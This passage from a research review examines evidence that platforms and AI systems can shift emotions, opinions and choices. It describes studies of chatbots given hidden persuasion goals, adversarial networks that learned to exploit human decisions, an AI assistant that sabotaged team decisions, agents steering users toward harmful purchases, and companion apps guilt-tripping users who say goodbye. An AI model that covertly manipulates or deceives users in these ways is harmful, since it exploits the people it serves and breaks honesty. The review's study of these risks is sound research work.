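The dispute returned in 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director at Facebook until 2017, told a US Senate subcommittee in written answers that emotional targeting had been widespread during her time there (*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025). She said the company had identified teenagers in a fragile emotional state and sold advertisers access to them. She had testified in person some weeks earlier, on 9 April. Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, described that testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". The rest of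 its reply, as quoted in *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China* (Ortutay, 2025), is about China.

In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Grassley (2025) said the 2017 denial appeared misleading and quoted internal messages about how to answer the newspaper. Joel Kaplan, then head of global public policy, had asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or feelings. "That's correct, unfortunately," replied Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer. The exchange undermines the confidence of the public denial, but it does not establish that targeting took place, because the executives may have been unable to confirm this only because nobody had yet checked.

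Even if the denial is accurate, an advertiser who knows that young people tend to feel insecure early in the week can simply buy more advertising on Mondays, without identifying anyone. This material is evidence that a company tried to detect moods and thought advertisers would be interested, but it doesn't include a test of whether insecure teenagers buy more.

### Hostile posts on X

The Facebook experiment did not show whether a feed changes people's feelings or only their words. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, asked people directly about their feelings. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

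The researchers altered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without needing the company's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and reordered it within about three seconds. An AI model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence or distrust of the other side, and flagged posts with at least four. Of the 1,256 people who completed the study in the summer of 2024, 727 were in an experiment that moved flagged posts far down the feed for half of them. The other 529 were in a second experiment, which added flagged posts to the feeds of half the participants. The changes began after three days with a normal feed and lasted a week.

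Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees and seeing more lowered it by 2.5, compared with the control groups. Both results are barely statistically significant, with confidence intervals that run from nearly zero to more than 4 degrees.

Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by a similar amount. This could mean either that two degrees is a large change or that feelings cooled little in those three years. The participants were all Democrats or Republicans who saw a fair amount of politics on X, in an election year, and the researchers did not test whether the change lasted more than a day after the study.

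Short questionnaires inside the feed measured emotions within moments of people seeing the altered posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger fell by about 5 points when the extension moved hostile posts down and rose by about 5 when it added them. Sadness changed in the same directions by about 4 points. A questionnaire after the study showed no significant difference in emotions, but it covered how often people had felt each one while using social media that week, so it can't show how quickly the anger faded.

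Because the posts were about politics, these feelings were integral to the ratings of the other party. If a platform put an advertisement or charity appeal where the researchers put their questions, while users were still angry, the feelings would be incidental to it. The experiment did not test whether people would then buy or give differently. The only behaviour it measured, activity on X such as sharing and liking posts, did not change significantly.

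The participants had agreed to install the extension, but most did not realise what it was doing. About 74% reported no effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes that the researchers had not made.

### A chatbot with a private goal

An AI assistant writes its own text, so it can do more than rearrange other people's posts. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was hard to miss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler chatbot could change its users' opinions without their noticing.

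The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and the other usual features, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. They chose it because few Americans have firm views on it, and because it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs or money.

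For the 1,422 people in the *stealth* group, the assistant had an extra instruction under the heading "Private confidential goals". When a conversation touched on work, taxes, poverty or a similar topic, the assistant was to add one or two sentences on UBI, arguing against whatever view the user had held at the start. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if the subject fit. Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction for the eight weeks. The remaining 632 did the same, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

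| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to UBI | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The stealth effect may be zero. The estimate of 0.034 was significant only in a one-sided test, the 1-percentage-point result was not significant, and there was no reliable difference in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment.

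A poor choice of AI model is an unlikely explanation. In a separate test before the launch, open arguments from the two models behind the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted opinions on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive.

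### Too rare, too brief or too long ago

The stealth assistant seldom had a chance to bring up UBI. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and those in the stealth group averaged about 65 over the whole period. UBI came up in roughly 3.4% of those conversations, or about two per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics about money to everyone's home page, and by the end the share had risen to 60%.

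A mention was not always an argument, because the assistant sometimes hedged, especially when it was supposed to oppose UBI. In the end, the instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who actually received the argument:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

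If low exposure explained the whole tenfold gap, this number would be close to 0.36. It is about a fifth of that, so low exposure accounts for a factor of two.

Velez and colleagues also checked whether more exposure produced a larger effect. They used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings the assistant would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings received 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. This test is weak because, even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is well within the confidence interval.

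Time also explains part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, while someone in the stealth group might have read two sentences about UBI a month before the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, twice the figure for the whole group. The comparison is only suggestive, because people's own choice of topics determined who was in this subgroup.

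Length could account for the remaining gap between 0.14 and 0.36, a factor of about two and a half. The sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an open one.

So secrecy may not be why the assistant's influence was weak. A pilot experiment on the same platform supports this. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, and secretly instructed it to tell half of them that social media is good for mental health. The other half got a balanced account. The hidden instruction shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the stealth effect on UBI, presumably because these users spent a whole conversation on the subject. The shift fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant.

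If opinions on UBI faded at the same rate, the 0.36 from the open conversation would have dropped to about 0.06 after nine weeks. The researchers had planned a second survey a month after the first, which would have tested this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. The tenfold gap therefore applies only to the day of the open conversation, and it might have been much narrower a month later.

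### What the users noticed

The stealth group rated the assistant about 0.12 standard deviations more biased and about 0.13 more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences barely reached significance, and people used the assistant as much as before. Still, the instruction seems to have changed users' opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of UBI, which makes it a poor way for a company to influence users.

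Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. Among 100 million users, one percentage point is a million people, although the confidence interval runs from 3.7 million people in the intended direction to 1.6 million in the other. A chatbot would also have fewer chances to influence people about elections, since only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterms, compared with 1.8% about economic problems and 4.5% about everyday money and work. A company could push harder than these researchers did, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only adding an instruction, but users would then be more likely to notice.

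The shortage of openings may limit emotional priming less than argument. An assistant would seem odd if it brought up basic income in a conversation about sinus trouble, but a prime does not have to be relevant to the later choice. The assistant could recommend a sad film to anyone who wanted something to watch. The request for money would still need its own opening, and the sooner it followed the film, the more likely the viewer would be to connect the two.

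## What a model of the individual user adds

Facebook's news feed experiment and the chatbot that worked basic income into ordinary conversations both had tiny average effects. The Facebook experiment didn't tailor its material to the person, and the chatbot did so only by arguing against each user's starting view. A system with a detailed user model could tailor its material more closely.

People differ in what makes them sad, what they do about it, and how they react to requests for money, so an average effect near zero can hide responses in both directions. A company with a record of each user's past responses could show each user what works on them, avoid stimuli that backfire, and wait for a receptive moment. The failed replications of word primes can't rule this out, because they measured average effects.

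Christopher Wylie, who exposed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, compares psychological warfare to hacking. In a passage quoted in Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, he says that a hacker looks for a weak point in a system, and that in psychological warfare the weak points are flaws in how people think. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises a more careful case made by the researchers Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz. Tailoring a message to someone's age or political party shouldn't help much if that person cares little about either, but tailoring it to their personality or moral values might. If so, disappointing results with demographic data are weak evidence of what a richer user model could do.

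### Training a machine to exploit human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a machine can learn to steer people's choices without anyone telling it which biases to exploit. Their method had three steps:

1. They recorded people playing a simple game in its normal form, and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move. The network kept a running summary of what the player had done and seen, which it updated after every move. It could then stand in for a human player.
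2. They trained a second network, the *adversary*, to control what this stand-in saw or won. The adversary received a reward whenever the stand-in did what the researchers wanted, and gradually changed its decisions to collect more rewards. This kind of trial and error, known as *reinforcement learning*, took hundreds of thousands of practice steps, far more than volunteers could have provided.
3. They tested the trained adversary on new people, whom they recruited online. In two of the three games, the stand-in followed the person's real moves and passed its summary to the adversary, which could adapt to that person as the game went on.

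In the first game, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 smiley faces to each square before it knew what the person would choose. The 157 participants still chose the target square 70% of the time.

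In simulated games, the adversary assigned rewards to the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. It first rewarded the target square continuously. Once the player had settled on that square, it rewarded the choice only now and then, saving the remaining rewards for later. If the player strayed, it briefly assigned more rewards to the target square.

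The second game tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could only change the order of the 350 shapes. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random one. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that nobody would be on the alert for them.

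In the third game, the human player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible made generous repayments at first to build trust, then cut them sharply, and paid back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also used the method for a benign aim, training an adversary to make the two players' earnings equal. It left a smaller gap than random repayments did.

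These results are good evidence that a machine can find exploitable patterns in human choices by itself, but weaker evidence that a user model helps. In the self-control game, the adversary had no information about the person, so it succeeded by exploiting a weakness that people tend to share. In the other two games, it responded to the person's moves. The researchers did not test an adversary that ignored those moves, so it is unclear how much of the shift from 50% to 70% came from tracking the individual.

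One comparison does show that the model's accuracy matters. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the target square 73% of the time. The adversary trained on human data achieved only 55% against the same algorithm. Against the human stand-in, the adversary trained on human data achieved 76%, and the one trained against the algorithm achieved 58%. Each adversary lost most of its influence when it faced the kind of player it hadn't learned from. Two people presumably differ much less than a person and an algorithm, so using the wrong person's data would probably reduce the influence less.

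*Learning to Lie* (2025) reports a related experiment on 25 teams of people, each with an AI assistant. The assistant behaved normally for ten rounds, then spent 15 rounds trying to damage the team's decisions. Scores fell significantly in the 13 teams whose assistant relied on a model of human behaviour learned from data, while in the 12 whose assistant relied on a model taken from cognitive theory, they fell, but not significantly. The difference between the two attacks was significant, though its size is uncertain with so few teams.

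All these machines had advantages that a fundraiser lacks. The adversary in the game with the squares received data on 100 choices in one sitting, whereas most people make only a few donations a year. It also received the outcome of each choice immediately and controlled every reward.

### What choosing the best stimulus is worth

A simple formula shows how much a system gains from knowing the person. Suppose it has K stimuli to choose from, such as five short films. The effect of a film on one person's giving, measured in the same units as d, varies with a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. The system predicts how each film would affect this person, and its predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects. If it always shows the film with the highest prediction, the expected effect is

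m + r × s × E(K)

where E(K) is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For K = 5 it is 1.16.

With perfect predictions, the chosen film would beat the average film by 1.16 standard deviations. Real predictions are partly wrong, and the highest of five is likely to be an overestimate. A film whose prediction is one standard deviation above average has a true effect only r standard deviations above average, so the system gets a fraction r of the possible gain.

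Take m = 0.05 and s = 0.15. These inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for emotional primes and donations. With weak predictions (r = 0.2), the expected effect is

0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 × 1.16 ≈ 0.085

and with very good ones (r = 0.8) it is

0.05 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 1.16 ≈ 0.19

| Accuracy of predictions | 5 stimuli | 20 stimuli | 100 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (random choice) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
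| r = 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

With the £1 bonus from the earlier examples, showing a film chosen at random adds 2 pence to the average donation. Choosing from five films adds 3.4 pence if the predictions of each user's response are weak, and 7.6 pence if they are very good. A good user model could nearly quadruple the effect of a weak prime, which would be valuable to a company with 100 million users. But even with an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person from the targeted group would give more than one from a control group only about 55 times in 100.

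The formula also partly supports the worry about averages. If m is zero, a system with five films and very good predictions still gets an effect of 0.14. But this depends on s. If the average effect is zero because the prime does nothing to anybody, s is also zero and no user model can help.

Experiments seldom reveal s, because each participant normally sees only one version of the stimulus. Researchers could look for it indirectly by checking whether gifts vary more among people who saw the film than among people who did not. But with s = 0.15, the standard deviation of gifts would rise by only about 1%, too little for a laboratory experiment to detect. Researchers could also compare subgroups, but this produces fragile results, like the difference between men and women after the film about mad cow disease.

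The formula assumes that effects follow a bell curve and that a person's response to one stimulus is unrelated to their response to another. The second assumption is doubtful, since someone who gives more after a sad film may also give more after a sad song. If responses to different stimuli have a correlation of 0.5, choosing among them gains about 30% less than the formula predicts. The system could still benefit from learning which people to show no stimulus.

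It also assumes that every stimulus works equally well on average. If one stimulus is much better than the rest, a company can find it by ordinary testing and show it to everyone. Small and Verrochi's photograph of a sad child had a larger effect than any in the table, and the charity did not need to know anything about the person viewing it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), built a system that argued with people in the UK about politics and worked much like the formula. At each turn it generated at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of two freely available models by 2.3 percentage points, from 7.3. For leading commercial models the gain was only 0.6 points,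 from 9.8. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar, which in the formula would mean a smaller s.

### Why good predictions need so much data

The most direct way to learn what works on someone is to try it repeatedly. Suppose a system has asked one person for money n times after each of the five films, and predicts that the film with the highest average gift will work best next time. The accuracy of its predictions is then

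r = √( s² / (s² + v/n) )

where v is the variance in the same person's gifts from one request to the next. A person's gifts depend on the cause, their bank balance and many other things besides the film, so v is likely to be large. If it makes up half of the total variance in gifts (v = 0.5), and s is still 0.15, one request after each film gives an r of about 0.2. Reaching 0.8 takes about 40 requests after each film, or 200 in all.

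An assistant that asked once a month would need nearly 17 years. By then the person's income, tastes and opinion of the assistant would have changed. Refusals are also data, but someone who always refuses gives the system nothing to compare. More stimuli make the problem worse, because the system has to try each one.

A system can get round this by learning from other people. If sad films increase gifts from anxious people, it can show one to an anxious user it has never asked to give. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which an algorithm learned, as the experiment ran, which charities to match with which participants from their characteristics. A separate phase then compared the best tailored rule with the best rule that ignored those characteristics. Any claim about personalisation needs this comparison, because a tailored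 message can beat a poor generic one without beating the best generic one.

Data from other people can help predict a user's response only to the extent that the user's known characteristics predict it. If those characteristics explain 4% of the variation in how people respond to a film, the correlation (r) between predicted and actual responses cannot exceed 0.2, even with data on a billion users. For r to reach 0.8, they would have to explain 64%.

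A system can also learn from behaviour that is more frequent than giving. A platform may record hundreds of clicks, pauses and skipped videos from one person in a day, which is closer to what the adversary had in the game with the squares. But these mainly show what holds the person's attention, and a film they watch to the end may have no effect on what they give afterwards.

### Experiments on tailored messages

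In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested personalisation with real donations in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. People wrote half of the posts and the AI model GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to somebody quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

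In the first experiment, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, they received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. This difference of about a quarter of a cent was significant (d = 0.12). Having an AI write the post made a similar difference (13.3% against 10.5%) and increased donations in both experiments.

Both experiments used the same AI posts but different human writers. The writers in the first were students and graduates trained in behavioural science, who wrote for all kinds of readers. Those in the second were ordinary Americans, who wrote their personalised posts for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. Readers in the second experiment rated the AI's personalised and generic posts about equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. The gain from personalisation may therefore have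 come mainly from people who knew their audience, and less from the AI's use of a profile. The donation results are inconclusive on this point, because the benefit of personalisation did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

The six charities were also competing for the same ten cents, so a gain for one could come at the expense of another, as with the exercises on the German crowdfunding site. The experiment is therefore better evidence that personalisation can redirect donations than that it can increase them.

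Posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones on some measures. They reduced donations in the first experiment, and in both experiments readers found the AI's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones. A company with an unreliable user model might do better without it.

Caffier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which personalised conversations with a chatbot led to larger donations. The comparison group talked to the chatbot about an unrelated subject, so the increase could have come from discussing charity, whether or not the conversation was personalised.

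Experiments on other kinds of persuasion also have mixed results. In four 2024 studies with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), these were significantly more influential than untailored messages on subjects that included exercise, the environment and charitable donations. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 demographic information about its opponent in a debate. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was then more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials. That comparison can't separate the effect of the personal information from the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. The advantage also appeared only for opinions that people held weakly or moderately.

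The largest test, by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, had 76,977 participants across three experiments. They personalised the model's replies in three ways: telling it what the person initially thought and why, training it on such data along with facts such as age and party, and using the data to choose among possible replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

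The gain from personal information was probably real, but only about a fifth as large as the gain from a better general instruction. A persuader with limited time would do better to improve the message for everyone.

Some of the more impressive claims for personalisation come from experiments that had no untailored version for comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion, in which analysis of the conversations afterwards suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy. In the fourth experiment, which included a group that received untailored answers, there was no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers.

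Yazan's team found that tailoring can backfire. They asked 407 people in the UK whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts had recommended. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For half of the participants, it used analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. In a neutral tone, the tailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the untailored one. This difference largely disappeared when the assistant also used praise and emojis. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had at first approved the funding changed their minds.

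The personalisation in this test was conspicuous. The assistant said it would explain things based on each person's background, which may have made people suspect it was trying to persuade them. The analogies also made its answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. An assistant that silently chose one film over another would have neither problem.

Meguellati and colleagues offer a weaker comparison from advertising. When AI and human advertisements were both tailored to people's personalities, people liked them about equally, with 51% preferring the AI's. When the advertisements instead relied on general principles such as authority or scarcity, 59% preferred the AI's. Since both kinds were tailored in the first case, the 51% result shows only that the AI was no better than people at tailoring.

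Given these experiments, large gains from demographic data are unlikely. But they don't test the strongest version of the argument, because none of the systems learned from a person's responses to earlier appeals, chose an emotional prime or waited for the right moment to ask.

### What a system can infer about traits and moods

Software can infer a good deal about people's lasting traits. Kosinski and colleagues predicted personal attributes from Facebook "likes" with high accuracy, and Youyou and colleagues found that computer models using likes judged personality more accurately than people did. But a trait may only weakly predict how someone will respond to a sad film. Suppose a system's estimates of anxiety correlate at 0.5 with people's actual anxiety, which correlates at 0.3 with the film's effect. If the errors in the estimates are unrelated to the effect, the estimates correlate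 with the effect at only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested whether AI models could predict biased choices by particular people. They had 1,100 people chat with a bot about subjects such as music and then make one of three hypothetical decisions. One decision was how to divide a road safety budget, and the share who favoured a particular split rose from 14% to 51% when the bot presented it as the current arrangement. The researchers then gave AI models each person's demographic details and chat messages, and asked the models to predict that person's choice.

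The models often reproduced the group's bias, though they sometimes exaggerated it enormously. They were much worse at predicting individuals' choices. The best model, GPT-4.1, had a precision of 0.685, where 1 would be perfect. Precision fell only slightly when the researchers replaced what the person had written with random text, so the model was making little use of the person's writing. By the published counts, someone who always guessed the most popular answer in each version of each scenario would have been right about 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individual participants.

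The test gave the models little useful information about each person. The conversations were short and scripted, and someone's opinion of 1990s music is unlikely to reveal how they would divide a safety budget. Newer models than those tested, which included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, might learn more from months of private conversation. But the study shows why good predictions about a group are not evidence of a good model of the individual user.

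A person's current mood is harder to infer because it changes quickly, but it would be more useful for deciding when to ask. Facebook's presentation about young users described detecting moods from posts and pictures, but didn't show how accurate this was. Wearable devices are another source of information about mood. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could receive their measurements.

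In those first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, they also moved towards the chatbot's position more often with the measurements (25 of 47 conversations, or 53%) than without (12 of 46, or 26%). These differences are striking for such a small study, but they don't show that the chatbot identified anyone's mood correctly.

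Wei and colleagues did not check whether the inferred emotions were right, and they gave the chatbot the measurements and the instructions together. In a preliminary test, judges almost always saw signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotion when it had both, compared with 15% of cases when it had only the instructions and 3% when it had only the measurements. The measurements therefore changed what the chatbot wrote, but made-up numbers might have done the same. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements (68% of its replies contained question marks, compared with 92% without them), so a more assertive style may have persuaded people, rather than its adaptation to emotion.

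A better test would give the chatbot someone else's heart rate in some of the conversations. If it persuaded people just as well, the advantage would not depend on their moods. Caffier and colleagues ran this kind of check with mismatched posts, and Pilli and Nallur with random text, but nobody has done it for mood.

A fundraising system that could read someone's mood accurately would still need to know whether that person gives more or less when sad. It could learn this only from gifts the person made in different moods, and because the donation record is already short, there would be very few gifts for each mood.

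## Chatbots that work on emotions before a decision

An AI system that can't predict how someone's mood will affect a decision can instead try to produce a feeling during a conversation and make its request while the feeling lasts. A chatbot has more ways to do this than a film or a news feed, because it can flatter people, make them feel guilty or become something like a friend. Researchers have tested chatbots that steered people towards bad choices, kept them talking after they had said goodbye, and won their trust before asking a favour. The effects were far larger than those of Facebook's altered news feeds, but it is less clear how much of them came from emotion.

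### An adviser with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three imaginary problems each and an AI agent to discuss them with. Half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The other half decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

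Each problem came with a fictional user's request and four options, one best and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an expensive one with features the user didn't need, and one with a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. The harmful ways of coping were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself. Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

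The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three agents, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- The *neutral* agent had instructions to give unbiased help that served the user.
- The *manipulative* agent had a hidden aim. Its instructions offered 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 points for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one.
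- The *strategy-enhanced* agent had the same aim, plus a list of manipulation tactics from research in psychology and social science.

All three agents also had the participant's scores on a short personality test, so the experiment can't show what a user profile added.

| Agent | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the best option | Coping: switched to a harmful option | Coping: switched to the best option |
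|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Strategy-enhanced | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The manipulative agent raised the rate of harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both domains. The paper's figures for purchases are inconsistent, however. Its abstract lists 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one, a gap of about 27 points rather than 33.

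The sample is small. The published percentages imply groups of 37 to 41 people, and each person made three decisions, which are not independent. But the gaps would still be statistically significant in both domains if each person's three decisions counted as one.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate over money than over emotional problems, because harmful switches were more common for purchases. But the neutral agent's users also made more harmful switches for purchases. When their rate in each domain is subtracted, the effect of manipulation is about the same in both. The best purchase was probably not obvious, since the neutral agent's users switched to a harmful product almost as often as to the best one.

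### Whether the tactics helped

The list of tactics did not detectably increase harmful switches, but with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a change of about ten percentage points in either direction. Compared with the plain agent, the strategy-enhanced agent had a larger effect on how highly people rated the product it promoted (d = 0.68 against 0.48) but a smaller effect on how highly they rated the coping strategy it promoted (0.34 against 0.56).

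In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, even the plain agent was instructed to work out the user's beliefs, desires and emotions, and to consider the weaknesses that went with their personality, before it chose a strategy. The experiment shows that a capable model with such instructions gains little from a list of tactics. Sabour and colleagues go a little too far when they infer that a hidden aim is enough to influence people without sophisticated tactics. The experiment doesn't show that an agent with only a financial incentive, such as a commission on sales, would do as much harm.

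The researchers classified the strategy-enhanced agent's replies by tactic. *Pleasure induction*, or making the user feel good, was the most common, accounting for 46% of replies about coping and 30% of those about purchases. Guilt was rare, at 5% and 2% respectively. When discussing purchases, the agent more often used diversion (23%) and justification (16%), and occasionally urgency or invented information (3% to 4% each).

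The agent usually tried to create pleasant feelings, but nobody measured whether it succeeded. One-sided advice could have produced the same switches without any change in mood. For example, an agent that dwells on the low price of a subscription product and never mentions the fees misleads the buyer about the facts. To separate the effect of mood from that of one-sided advice, researchers would need to test a second agent that has the same hidden aim but is told to avoid emotional language.

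Participants also spent no money and did not have to live with the consequences, so they had little reason to be careful. The products had no names or brands, so participants could not look up reviews and had to rely on the written descriptions and the agent. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to influence. An experiment in which people spend their own money would be more informative than a larger version of this one.

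Few participants said they had noticed signs of an ulterior motive. In written comments about purchases, 13% of those with the manipulative agent and 29% with the strategy-enhanced agent mentioned such signs, compared with none with the neutral agent. In comments about emotional problems, the figures were 8%, 10% and 2.5%, respectively. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have had suspicions. At least three-quarters of participants in every group described their agent as helpful.

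### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, and their makers generally benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how these chatbots respond when someone tries to leave. An AI model playing a user exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps, and two people independently checked them for emotional manipulation.

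The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and nearly as many pressured the user to answer a question. Another 16% appealed to fear of missing out, for example by hinting that the chatbot still had something to tell or show. In 13%, the chatbot described holding the user back or acted as if the user needed permission to leave.

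These figures describe what happens after users say goodbye, which most users may not do. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users announced that they were leaving.

An experiment then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In it, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built. They then had to say goodbye, and the chatbot sent either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

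| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Fear of missing out had the largest effect (d = 1.02 for time and 1.31 for messages). De Freitas and colleagues correctly describe this as up to 14 times more messages, but the effect is smaller than that sounds because hardly anyone answered a neutral goodbye. The strongest tactic added 82 seconds and three to four messages.

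Some of that gain arises simply because a neutral goodbye needs no answer, while someone who wants to know what the chatbot has left to tell has to write back. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, so most people had stayed longer without changing their minds.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

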